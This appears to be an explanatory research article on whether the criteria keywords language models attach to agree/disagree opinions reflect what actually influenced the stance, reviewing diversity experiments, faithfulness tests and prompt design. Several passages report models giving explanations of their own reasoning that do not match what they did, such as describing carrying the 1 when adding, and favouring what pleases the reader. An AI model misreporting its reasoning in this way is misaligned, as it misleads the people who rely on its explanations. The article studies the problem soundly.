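# Criteria-tagged opinions from language models: do the stated criteria reflect the reasons behind the stance?

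## What criteria-tagged opinions are and what it would mean for the criteria to be true

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give an opinion on a statement together with a few keywords for what mattered to that opinion. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, print several such opinions that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote about the statement "It's good to be a hard worker". Two of them, with the explanations shortened:

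| Stance | Criteria | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | productivity, success, goals | Hard work raises output and helps people get where they want to go |
| Disagree | work-life balance, burnout, stress | Hard work can crowd out the rest of life and wear people down |

A *criteria-tagged opinion* is a stance with its criteria and usually a written reason. The *stance* is the model's position on the statement. The *criteria* are the words or short phrases the model gives as what mattered for the stance. The *written reason* is the sentence or two of free text that explains the stance.

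Hayati and colleagues wanted the criteria mainly to draw more varied opinions out of models and to measure how varied those opinions were. But they also remark that the list can be seen as "reflecting the model's values", which is a much stronger claim about three keywords. If it were right, anyone could identify a model's values by tallying its criteria over a few thousand statements. Whether it is right depends on what "reflecting" means and on how the model generates the criteria.

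### How the words get onto the page

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes the request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It cannot change earlier tokens. The model learns to do this in a first phase of training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes as learning to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue.

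In the format that Hayati and colleagues used, the stance comes first, then the criteria, then the reason. Write *q* for the request and any opinions already on the page, and *s*, *c* and *r* for stance, criteria and reason. The probability of a whole opinion is then

$$P(s, c, r \mid q) = P(s \mid q)\; P(c \mid q, s)\; P(r \mid q, s, c)$$

The model wrote "burnout, stress" after "disagree", so those written words cannot have caused the stance. It wrote the reason last, with the criteria already in its context, so it is not very surprising if the reason and the criteria match.

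Something related to burnout could still have influenced the model before it wrote "disagree". Models do prepare words ahead of time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku completing a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the model had already activated "rabbit" as a word to end on, and when the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. We would need experiments to find out whether considerations such as burnout are active before a stance in the same way, because the order of the words on the page doesn't settle it.

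### Three things a criterion could be true of

The criterion "burnout" in the disagreeing opinion could be true in three senses. It could be true as a summary, meaning that the written reason is about burnout. It could be true as an influence, meaning that burnout made GPT-4 more likely to write "disagree" here. Or it could be true as a standard, meaning that GPT-4 generally treats burnout as a reason against something, whether the statement concerns overtime, cramming for exams or taking a second job.

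None of these implies the others. Suppose GPT-4 wrote "disagree" only because the request allowed both stances and the text already contained an agreement. The reason that follows is about burnout, so the summary is correct. But GPT-4 would also have disagreed with a statement about hard work that tires nobody, and burnout doesn't affect its stances on overtime or exams.

Burnout might instead have tipped the stance because the statement resembles a lot of training text about exhausted employees, even though the written reason mentions only missed family dinners and burnout has no effect on the model's stances on other topics. Burnout then influenced the stance, but the criterion is wrong as a summary of the written reason and is not a standard the model applies generally. Or the model might count burnout against overtime, cramming and second jobs quite reliably, but produce this "disagree"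 because it was asked for both stances, and again give family dinners as the reason. The criterion then names a real standard that did not affect this stance.

A standard that "generally" applies need not decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle against breaking promises makes every broken promise wrong overall, while a contributory one makes an action worse for being a broken promise but allows that the same action may be better for being kindly meant. Only the contributory reading makes sense for criteria, since a model lists several at once and they can conflict. So if the model agrees with a single statement despite burnout, that doesn't show that burnout isn't one of its standards. A standard would have to appear as a tendency across many statements. Some philosophers,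 most famously Jonathan Dancy, doubt that moral reasons are even that regular, because a feature that counts against one action may be irrelevant to another. If a model's stances work like that, a criterion could influence the stance each time it appears and still not be a standard.

There is already some reason for pessimism about standards. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six laboratories to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. Given only a description of the situation, the models made predictions that barely correlated with their measured behaviour (+0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Framing the question as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the correlation to +0.09, and asking the same models about AI agents in general raised it to +0.16.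 These figures do not carry over directly to criteria, because listing criteria is different from predicting behaviour, and opinions about hard work may well be easier to describe than behaviour under pressure. But they raise the possibility that a criterion describes AI assistants in general, and fits the model that wrote it only as far as that model is typical.

### Plausible, faithful, consistent

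Research on explaining AI systems has terms for part of this. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the model, and *faithful* if it names what influenced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made the standard case for keeping the two apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though the terms are older. They give the worrying example of a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, finds the attached explanation convincing, and assumes it is the model's actual reasoning.

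Jacovi and Goldberg also show how an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. So when Hayati and colleagues had annotators confirm that criteria fit the written reasons, the annotators were checking whether the criteria summarised those reasons, and could not have told from reading whether the criteria influenced the stance.

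Anthropic's researchers found a case of this gap in arithmetic. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and identified two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1, a sound method taught in schools but not the one it used. The researchers guess that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to work out for itself how to do them. Something similar could easily happen with opinions, because the training text is full of people saying they object to overwork because of burnout. The mismatch would be much harder to notice with an opinion, because there is no textbook method to compare with the model's own.

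Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful it is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than reject it over one counterexample. Three keywords need this leniency more than most explanations because they are bound to leave out some of what influenced the stance (an *omitted influence*). That is acceptable if the omitted influence is minor. Naming something that made no difference (a *criterion without effect*) is a worse failure.

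Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results can vary across tasks and models. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt a model's explanations of its own answers. The same process produces both the answer and the explanation, the model has no separate view of that process, and models tend to favour what will please the reader. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer. The request for criteria is part of *q* in the formula above, so it can shift the stance before the model has written any criteria.

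*Consistency* is agreement among a model's stances and criteria across repeated, reworded or related questions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature links consistency to faithfulness, on the reasoning that if similar inputs get similar answers, the explanations should also be similar, and something is wrong with them if they aren't. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that it is unclear what counts as similar. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and so can running the same prompt again. Inconsistent criteria are therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. Consistent criteria are even weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model that wrote "respect" after every stance would also be consistent.

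### Whose reasons?

The stance may not belong to the model, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. GPT-4 took both sides on hard work because the prompt asked for opinions "from different people". That is hard to reconcile with the remark that the criteria reflect the model's values, since the model would then have to value everything that anyone might bring up.

Marks and colleagues compare a language model to an author who can write many characters. One of their examples is a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference and gets a lukewarm one, because David is after the same job. David's ambition explains what David does. It does not explain why the author wrote a David like that. In the same way, burnout may be exactly what the imagined opponent of hard work minds, and the criterion may describe that person very well, while the model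 wrote the opinion because the request called for variety. On this account even a plain answer comes from a character, the helpful "Assistant" that later training shapes, and a model's "own" opinion is the one the Assistant gives when nobody has asked for someone else's. (Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.)

One practical way to find a model's own opinion is to make it pick a side. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) did this with six models on 220 contested questions, then asked them in fresh conversations to argue for one side or the other. On a scale where 4 means that the text fully follows the request, the models averaged 3.87, with almost no trace of the side they had picked. They also stated the assigned view as their own in 99% of these replies, so "I believe" doesn't distinguish a model's own opinion from an assigned one.

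In the three models whose internals could be inspected, Pradhan and colleagues could still read the picked side from the activations in every type of conversation. The clearest case was Ministral 14B on public policy, where they read its side correctly 88% of the time against a baseline of 53%, even though its replies followed users' own leanings almost perfectly. Pushing the activations away from the model's side reversed two models' replies to users who were thinking a question through, but left the arguments written on request unchanged. When a model writes an opinion to order, then, its own position seems to be present without affecting the text, and criteria attached to that opinion could hardly reflect that position. This is an inference, since the models in this experiment wrote arguments rather than keyword lists, but it seems fairly safe.

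Some models may have few opinions of their own. Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions when forced to choose, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 4%.

Role-play involving factual claims produces a similar result. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The models asserted claims the figures would have believed but that are now known to be false, yet the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones changed little.

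A language model is not fully separate from the characters it writes. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared characters' choices in simulated stories with the choices the same model made without the persona. In three out of four choices, the model's default was already something the persona would accept, and where the two differed, the model was more cautious. An imagined opponent of hard work may therefore have some of GPT-4's own habits, and the criteria don't show which ones come from the model.

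Imagined people are also poor stand-ins for real ones. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares three prompts: a plain survey question, a request to answer as a person from a given country, and a request to predict how such a person would answer. The answers differ, and prediction moves them most clearly towards the real survey results. When a model is asked for opinions "from different people", it is unclear which of these it is doing. The reasons models give for imagined people are even less faithful to real ones. According to *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), a model that simulates consumers tends to repeat a product's intended selling points as reasons in its favour, even when the real respondent rejected those points.

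### What one word leaves out

Even if all that is settled and the stance is the model's own, a single word is hard to call true or false. Another of GPT-4's opinions against hard work lists "leisure, family, health". The written reason makes clear that hard work takes time away from family. Without that reason, "family" could just as well be a criterion in favor of hard work, because people work hard to feed their families.

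A criterion word alone often doesn't show which stance it supports. A worked example in Hayati and colleagues' prompt, on whether it is okay to have privacy, uses "security" on both sides, because privacy protects sensitive matters and less privacy makes surveillance easier. ChatGPT did the same with "authority" on whether people should do what they are told. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a system that supplies much of this missing information. For each value, it labels whether the value is relevant to the situation and whether it supports the action, opposes it or could go either way, and it writes a sentence explaining the connection. In their sample outputs, "safety" opposes driving at the maximum speed of the road and supports honking ten times at a driver who cuts in.

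The weight of each criterion is harder to recover. "Productivity, success, goals" could be three equal considerations, or one that determines the stance and two that the model listed because they often appear beside it in text. A relevance score does not distinguish these cases, since a value can be relevant and still have little weight.

To test whether "family" influenced a stance, someone first has to decide which way it was supposed to shift the stance, and how. The obvious place to look is the written reason, which the model produced after both the stance and the word.

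## Asking a model for stances with criteria

A model writes its criteria and its reason in response to a prompt, so the prompt's wording limits what either can be evidence of. Hayati and colleagues wanted varied opinions and were thinking of how debaters argue. A debater who frames a case around "creativity" will argue differently from one who frames it around "power dynamics", so a model that has to name a frame for every opinion might repeat itself less.

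### The original prompt

The prompt contains a statement and an instruction to give as many opinions on it as possible from different people. Each opinion must include "Agree" or "Disagree", a few one-word or one-phrase criteria that matter for it, and an explanation. The model has to answer with a Python dictionary, which lets a program look up each part by its label. The opinions are numbered, and each has entries for the stance, the list of criteria and the reason.

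In one-shot prompting, the prompt includes a worked example before the statement. The example contains another statement, the same request, and ten finished opinions, five agreeing and five disagreeing. Five-shot prompting uses five such examples, and zero-shot prompting uses none.

In the example on privacy, the first opinion agrees, lists the criteria "personal boundaries" and "autonomy", and explains that privacy lets people establish personal boundaries and maintain their autonomy. All nineteen criteria in this example reappear in the reasons beside them (one as "vulnerable" instead of "vulnerability"). A model that continues this pattern will produce criteria that summarise the reason, regardless of what influenced the stance.

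Some models of the time often failed to follow the format. On claims from an online debating forum, Llama 2 70B gave malformed answers 67% of the time with criteria and 49% without, and Mistral 7B did worse.

### What the criteria did for diversity

The main experiment used six models that newer ones have since replaced. Four were from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and the other two were Meta's Llama 3 and Mistral's Mixtral. Hayati and colleagues sampled 500 of the statements from Social-Chem-101, a dataset of short judgements about behaviour written by crowd workers, such as "You're expected to do what you are told". The other 67 were thread titles from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post a claim and invite others to argue against it.

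Each model answered once with criteria and once in "free form", with only a stance and a reason. A second, smaller model then turned every reason into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) that lies close to the embeddings of sentences with similar meaning. If a statement has *n* reasons with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, its diversity score is the mean cosine distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

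The score is 0 if all the reasons have the same embedding and rises as they spread apart. These are the averages over all statements:

| Model | Social norms, free form | Social norms, criteria | Debate claims, free form | Debate claims, criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.195 | 0.267 | 0.153 | 0.205 |
| Mixtral | 0.266 | 0.319 | 0.135 | 0.191 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.287 | 0.310 | 0.237 | 0.283 |
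| Llama 3 70B | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.348 | 0.376 |
| GPT-4 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.378 |
| GPT-4, no example | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.267 | 0.241 |

Asking for criteria helped the weakest models most. GPT-4 gained almost nothing, Llama 3 did slightly worse on the debate claims, and GPT-4o was the only strong model that clearly improved, and only on the debate claims. Without the worked example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied, and Hayati and colleagues suspect that the word "criteria" confused the model. Five examples gave lower scores than one.

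The formula compares only the reasons, not the criteria. Since the model writes each reason after its criteria, a higher score means that writing the criteria first made the reasons more varied. This is decent evidence that criteria influence reasons, at least in weak models, but it doesn't show that they played any part in the stance.

The score is also a rough guide to variety. Hayati and colleagues note on their project page that statements with widely spread reasons do not always have many distinct criteria. Crowd workers who compared GPT-3.5's opinions with and without criteria found the ones with criteria more diverse for about 60% of the social norms, but for only 37% of the debate claims when the opinions agreed with the claim.

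### Recall prompting and the supply of criteria

Hayati and colleagues used a second procedure, step-by-step recall prompting, to find out how many different considerations a model could come up with. The procedure includes no worked example. The model first writes a single opinion. The researchers then include that opinion, in dictionary form, in the next prompt and ask for opinions from 2 different people, then from 5, 8, 11 and so on up to 20. GPT-4 sorted the resulting criteria into groups of near-synonyms, and the researchers counted the groups.

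On social norms, the median was 8 groups for agreeing opinions and 7 for disagreeing ones. On debate claims, it was 7 for both. Hayati and colleagues also tested hate speech labelling, which gave 4 groups for "hate" and 5 for "not hate", and short story continuation, which gave 20. They concluded that the number of perspectives a model can produce reaches a saturation point, and does so sooner on less subjective tasks.

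Both conclusions are somewhat too strong. The curves may not have levelled off by 20 opinions, as the paper acknowledges, so 8 and 7 may not be GPT-4's maximum. The story figure is not comparable with the others, because stories have no sides and all twenty continuations count together, whereas twenty opinions on a norm are split into about ten per side. Adding the two sides gives roughly 15 for social norms and 9 for hate speech, which still leaves stories ahead, but by much less. The argument about subjectivity is also close to circular, because the number of groups is the main evidence that one task is more subjective than another.

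Asking again does seem to get more answers from newer models. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, had ten models write about, for example, a well-known chemist. Ten separate requests produced only two to four different names on average. Asking repeatedly for someone new produced far more, and asking for ten people at once helped too, though less. But 22% of the repeat rounds added no new valid name, mostly because the model named someone the prompt had already ruled out. Names are easier to count than considerations, so the figure for opinions could well differ.

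### Later uses of the method

The most direct reuse is in *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026), which describes a system that turns Reddit discussions into news articles. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write six opinions with criteria for each statement, without a worked example, and scored them with the same kind of distance measure. The opinions scored 0.466 on social norms and 0.478 on debate claims, higher than anything in the table. Giving the model related documents lowered the scores slightly. These results are surprising because GPT-4 did poorly without an example, but the model, the wording and the number of opinions all differ. Ghosh and colleagues also did not run their prompt without the criteria, so the criteria may not have contributed to the high scores.

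The best evidence on more recent models comes from essays. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human contributions to 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by models from five companies. When each model simply answered the debate question, only 3.4% of the models' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. When a model had to write a set of essays in one call and make them as different as possible, the unique share rose to between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini). Even then, a typical model covered only about half of the human writers' distinct arguments, and a good part of the added variety matched nothing they wrote.

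None of this later work repeats the comparison with and without criteria. GPT-4's gain on social norms was already down to 0.004, so there is little reason to expect that asking for criteria makes a current model's opinions much more varied. People who ask for criteria today presumably want to understand the stance better, and that calls for different choices in the prompt.

### Whose opinion, and how many per call

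Asking a model for many people's opinions produces the range of things that can be said about a statement, which is useful for training a classifier or preparing for a debate. Asking for the model's own opinion produces an answer that a criterion could in principle explain. The results can differ greatly. When GPT-4 generated 20 opinions per social norm, it split them evenly between agreeing and disagreeing for all but one of 200 statements.

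Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, used the same dataset but made GPT-4o choose one of four answers, two agreeing and two disagreeing, in response to three rewordings of the question. They kept only statements on which human annotators had disagreed. On a scale where 0 means the same side every time and 1 means an even split, GPT-4o scored 0.076. If GPT-4 was similarly consistent, half of its twenty opinions argued for a side it would hardly ever choose.

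Wang and colleagues also used recall prompting for comparison when they asked models to name people, and it did better than a plain request. They left it out of the social-norm questions because requiring a model to give an answer and then a different one in effect forces it to change its stance. That is also a good reason to leave it out of tests of faithfulness.

A designer who wants many people's opinions should say who the people are, though the stated criteria will then belong to the assigned personas. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) compared ways of varying opinions across seven chat models and 100 open-ended questions, with one answer per call. An instruction to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and neither did a higher temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. One sentence assigning an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, spread the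 opinions about two and a half times as much as the best of the simpler methods. Adding age, race and location did not reliably help and made three models' opinions less varied.

The number of opinions requested per call also matters, because repeated calls can return the same answer too often. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. They also gave it descriptions of survey respondents and put the same question to the same imagined person 50 times. In 57% of cases, all 50 answers were identical. When they instead asked in a single call how the whole population would answer, the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey distribution fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

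Asking for many answers in one call is therefore better for estimating public opinion. For studying a model's own stance, the repetition that Jang and colleagues treat as a failure is useful, because a stance that the model gives 50 times out of 50 is stable enough for researchers to investigate what produced it.

Another drawback of a list is that every opinion after the first depends on the ones before it. If GPT-4 wrote its opinions against hard work in the order in which Hayati and colleagues print them, "family" may appear in the second mainly because the first had already used "burnout". Separate calls avoid this because the model doesn't see its earlier opinions.

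Some designers ask for a probability with each answer, which would at least separate the stances a model rates as likely from the ones it adds to fill the list. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reprints such a prompt, known as Verbalized Sampling. The method produced less variety than a simpler prompt in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). GPT-4o covered 84% of the possible answers to simple questions when Verbalized Sampling let it give up to 50, and 90% when the prompt just asked for all of them.

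Models can also return long lists incomplete. Kim and colleagues gave up on JSON, a format much like the Python dictionary, because several models dropped essays or cut them short when they had to fit more than three into it. One-sentence opinions are less at risk, but they are worth counting in case some are missing.

### How a balanced example can dictate the stances

Hayati and colleagues' results suggest that the example in their prompt influences both the number and the content of the opinions a model writes. GPT-4 wrote 9.9 opinions on average after an example with ten and 6.8 without one, and they attribute the lower diversity with five examples to models sticking more closely to what the examples contain. Yet they say that their example of five agreeing and five disagreeing opinions influences neither number nor content, because models sometimes produced fewer than ten opinions or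 an uneven split. The uneven splits they report in detail come from recall prompting, which had no balanced example.

The stances are probably just as easy to copy. In the privacy example, they alternate strictly between agree and disagree, starting with agree. A model continuing that pattern can get the sixth stance right from its position in the list, without using the statement. GPT-3.5 also wrote opinions on both sides of "It is wrong to knowingly transmit diseases to other people", one of the statements for which crowd workers saw opinions. The most likely explanation for the disagreeing opinions is that the format had a place for them.

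Removing the example does not fully solve this. The runs that split evenly on 199 of 200 social norms had no example, so asking for "Agree" or "Disagree" from different people must be enough to cause the split, at least on topics where both sides are easy to argue. On hate speech, GPT-4 split its 20 opinions unevenly for 37.5% of the texts. Kim and colleagues found a smaller shift toward an even split, also with no balanced example in the prompt. On debates with two clear sides, 56.1% of their models' ordinary essays supported the proposal, compared with 49.6% of the deliberately varied ones.

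A blank template can reintroduce the pattern. The stance field in Hayati and colleagues' zero-shot template contains "Agree or Disagree", which is harmless enough. But the template Ghosh and colleagues used with retrieved documents already has "Agree" filled in for opinion 1 and "Disagree" for opinion 2, with two criteria each.

For a faithfulness test, it seems best to leave the example out of the prompt, since current models rarely need one to produce a valid dictionary. A researcher who does need one can measure its effect on the stances by running the prompt with an example of eight agreeing opinions and two disagreeing ones, then with the proportions reversed. If the stances on new statements shift to match, the model is giving criteria for stances that came from the example.

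### The list of criteria

Hayati and colleagues let the model word its criteria freely, so it can produce ones the designer never thought of. But "freedom", "autonomy", "independence" and "individuality" count as four criteria until someone groups them, and grouping introduces its own errors.

A fixed list of criteria makes answers comparable across statements and models, and it lets the designer prepare a test for every item in advance. It can also reveal omissions, because the model can mark each item as having mattered or not, whereas a criterion missing from an open answer is ambiguous. But a model that has to choose from a list will choose something, even if what influenced it isn't there. The order of the list may also matter. Jang and colleagues brought simulated survey answers 21% closer to the real ones just by shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls.

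A sensible compromise is to collect open answers on a few hundred statements, build the list of criteria from those answers, keep an "other" field, and shuffle the list for every call.

The number of criteria also matters. The profanity example in the original prompt has two to four criteria per opinion, and all six of GPT-4's printed opinions on hard work have exactly three. It is unlikely that exactly three things mattered every time. Extra criteria make a list harder to refute. A list as broad as "Fulfillment, achievement, self-esteem" is likely to include at least one criterion that had some connection with the stance. A single criterion is much easier to prove wrong, but it leaves out influences that the model might have named if allowed more. Asking for up to three criteria and stating that one is enough allows for several influences without encouraging padding.

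Ranking the criteria takes a few extra words and gives an experimenter more to test. If "burnout" comes first and "stress" third, then removing burnout from the case should change the stance more often than removing stress. An unranked list would be compatible with any pattern of results. The ranking may be as unfaithful as the criteria, but then the test will show it. The model should also mark whether each criterion counts for or against the statement, as Sorensen and colleagues' system does for values, because a criterion like "family" could count either way.

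### A prompt for testing faithfulness

Put together, these choices give a prompt along these lines:

> Statement: [statement]
>
> Do you agree or disagree? Give your own position, not one that other people might hold, and choose one side. If you have no position, write "none" and stop.
>
> Name up to three things that moved you towards your answer or away from it, starting with the one that mattered most. One is enough. Use a word or short phrase for each, and mark whether it counts for or against the statement.
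>
> Then explain your answer in one or two sentences. Return the stance, the criteria and the reason as JSON.

This prompt would be bad at eliciting diverse opinions because most models would give nearly the same answer every time, and the distance score would be close to zero. A prompt for diversity should do the reverse on almost every point. It should request many opinions at once or keep asking for new ones, assign them to specific people, and leave the vocabulary open.

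The criteria here are also meant to be considerations that influenced the model's stance, whereas the original prompt asks for whatever is important for somebody's opinion. The wording avoids the stricter "things without which you would have answered differently" because, if burnout and family were each enough to make a model oppose overwork, the model would have to list neither.

Models can answer "none" because some have few opinions. If a model is forced to take a stance, the criteria it gives may reflect little more than the pressure to answer. The share of "none" answers is worth reporting, because a model that takes a stance only on the easy statements will look more faithful than it is.

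Researchers need to ask about each statement in a fresh conversation, repeated perhaps twenty times, to establish that the model has a stable stance to explain. They also need to ask the same question without requesting criteria or a reason, as a control for the side effect of asking that Herrewijnen and colleagues warned about. If a model agrees in the control but disagrees when it has to give criteria, the request itself influenced the stance, and the model is unlikely to list that influence.

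Models may be no better at reporting what influenced their stance, as this prompt instructs, than they were at predicting their own behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's study. But the answer "burnout, against" to this prompt amounts to a claim that burnout pushed the model towards "disagree". An experimenter can test that claim by asking the model about hard work that doesn't tire anyone.

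## Checking the criteria against the written reason and grouping synonyms

Testing a criterion by experiment takes at least one new version of the statement, and a few thousand opinions can easily contain ten thousand criteria. First discarding the criteria that don't fit the model's written reason, and merging the ones that mean the same thing, saves a lot of work.

### Does the reason support its criteria?

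Hayati and colleagues had two undergraduates read opinions by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and judge whether the criteria conveyed the main message of the reason. The undergraduates read 100 opinions for each combination of model, dataset and number of worked examples, 800 in all. In every combination they accepted at least 96 of the 100, and they agreed with each other at least 95% of the time.

Most of the accepted criteria are explicit, meaning that they match words in the reason. Others are implicit, such as "personality" and "temperament" when the reason is that some people are irritable by nature. When GPT-3.5 was given one worked example, 72 of the 100 opinions on social norms had explicit criteria and 24 had implicit ones.

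An opinion with almost no content can pass this check. On whether people should do what they are told, GPT-3 gave the criteria "authority" and "respect", and its reason, that you should respect authority and do what you are told, just adds the criteria to the statement.

GPT-3 did something similar with "If you're a nudist, you should go to a nudist beach". Its criteria, "nudist" and "beach", only repeat the statement, although the reason explains that nudists can be around like-minded people there and feel comfortable. The annotators thought "like-minded", "comfortable" or "community" would have been better criteria, but still counted "nudist" and "beach" as supported. So the 96% includes criteria that miss the main point of the reason.

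The check also assumes that the reason fits the stance. Hayati and colleagues tested this separately and found that it did for more than 98% of opinions. In one exception, GPT-3.5 generated a stance against the statement that it's okay to want your partner to do more chores, but a reason that supports it. Criteria that match this reason would pass the check but be counted as reasons to disagree.

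In a newer check, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*) had GPT-4.1 mini tag sentences of medical advice that other models had written. The tags covered four values, including autonomy and justice, and two reviewers accepted them on about 86% of 1,119 sentences. The tasks differ too much to compare this directly with the 96%, but some of the errors seem relevant to criteria. The model tagged routine follow-up plans and vague mentions of trust or dignity as expressing one of the four values. The 86% doesn't account for missing tags, which the reviewers did not look for.

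### Why a high score is evidence only of coherence

Whether a model writes the criteria or the reason first, it can make the second fit the first, regardless of what produced the stance. It can also do this when the position is assigned, as in Pradhan and colleagues' experiment. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) includes one prompt instructing a model to defend an answer as plausible "no matter what" and another instructing it to argue the opposite. Criteria taken from either resulting argument would presumably fit it very well.

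Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, sets a higher standard for models that explain human choices. The evidence must rule out weaker alternatives, such as a system that learns what the person chose and then makes up a reason.

As a control for the support check, a researcher could give a second model only the statement and the first model's stance, ask it for criteria and a reason, and have annotators judge those too. If the second model also scored 96%, which seems very likely, the score would not be evidence about what influenced the first model.

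*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) similarly argues that existing faithfulness tests look only at a model's outputs, and so measure only whether those outputs are consistent with each other. This objection clearly applies to the support check, which leaves the facts of the case unchanged. It may be too harsh on tests that change those facts, since a changed answer is at least some evidence of what influences the model's answers.

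Another problem is that many criteria can fit the same text. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food benefits. For each comment, the models recorded the stance, the main argument in one or two words, and a one-sentence explanation. This is nearly the format of a criteria-tagged opinion, except that the opinions were the commenters'. The models got the stance right at least 92% of the time, but all four chose the same group of arguments for only 1.4% of comments. For one convenience store worker's comment, their labels included "small store burden" and "inventory waste". Both fit, so an annotator who accepted one would have no reason to reject the other.

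A failed check is more informative than a passed one. If a criterion doesn't fit the written reason, at least one of them is incomplete, and an experimenter can't use the reason to work out whether the criterion counts for or against the stance.

### Grouping the synonyms

Raw word counts are misleading because models use several words for the same idea. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that people mostly write "important", while models also write "crucial", "significant" and "authoritative". If criteria follow the same pattern, raw counts will overstate how many different considerations a model raises and understate how often it raises each one.

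Hayati and colleagues had GPT-4 do the grouping. The prompt contained three worked examples and an instruction to group words that "are synonyms or have the same meaning". Two annotators then inspected 1,159 groups from 100 statements. On average they accepted 81% of the groups, and they agreed with each other on 89%. (The paper also says that both annotators rejected 91 groups, or 5.8% of the total, which doesn't match 1,159, so these figures are probably only approximate.)

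The rejected groups contain several kinds of error, and each would damage a later experiment in its own way:

| Error | Example group | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites together | distractions, concentration | Adding one to a case should have the opposite effect to adding the other, so the results may cancel out |
| Cause with effect | internet addiction, social isolation | Removing the isolation from a case leaves the addiction in place |
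| Subtopics merged | mental health, physical health, long-term healing | A model may respond to only one of them |

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. Its worked examples put "padding" with "safety" and "acceptance" with "security", and neither pair is synonymous.

Grouping by embeddings can also merge opposing criteria. Najera and colleagues found "healthy food access", an argument for the rule, grouped with "reduced food access", an argument against it, and had to separate the two by hand. Grouping the criteria for and against a statement separately is safer, and it is easy if the prompt has asked the model to mark which side each criterion supports.

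Hayati and colleagues' annotators looked for words that didn't belong in a group, but not for synonyms that GPT-4 had put in different groups. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these two kinds of grouping error bias results in opposite directions. With criteria, splitting synonyms makes a model's considerations look more varied than they are, and merging different ideas makes them look less varied. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes a check for both errors on groups of factual claims. The groups scored 4.17 out of 5 for cohesion, and the missing rate, which covers claims left out of a group they belonged in, was about 14%.

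The 81% may also be too high because the annotators judged finished groups, and people easily accept groups they would never have made themselves. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) instead compares models' groupings of errors in generated text with reference groupings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models scored between 0.07 and 0.17 on real data, although the best reached 0.83 on synthetic data. Criteria are shorter and probably easier to group than descriptions of errors, but a researcher should still have someone group a sample without seeing the model's groups.

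### The same words grouped twice

GPT-4's six printed opinions on "It's good to be a hard worker" contain nine different criteria on each side. Here they are under a strict grouping, which merges only near-synonyms, and under a coarse one:

| Grouping | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | productivity; success + achievement; goals; fulfillment; self-esteem; resilience + hardiness; determination | work-life balance; burnout; stress; leisure; family; health; peace of mind + restfulness; contentment |
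| Number of groups | 7 | 8 |
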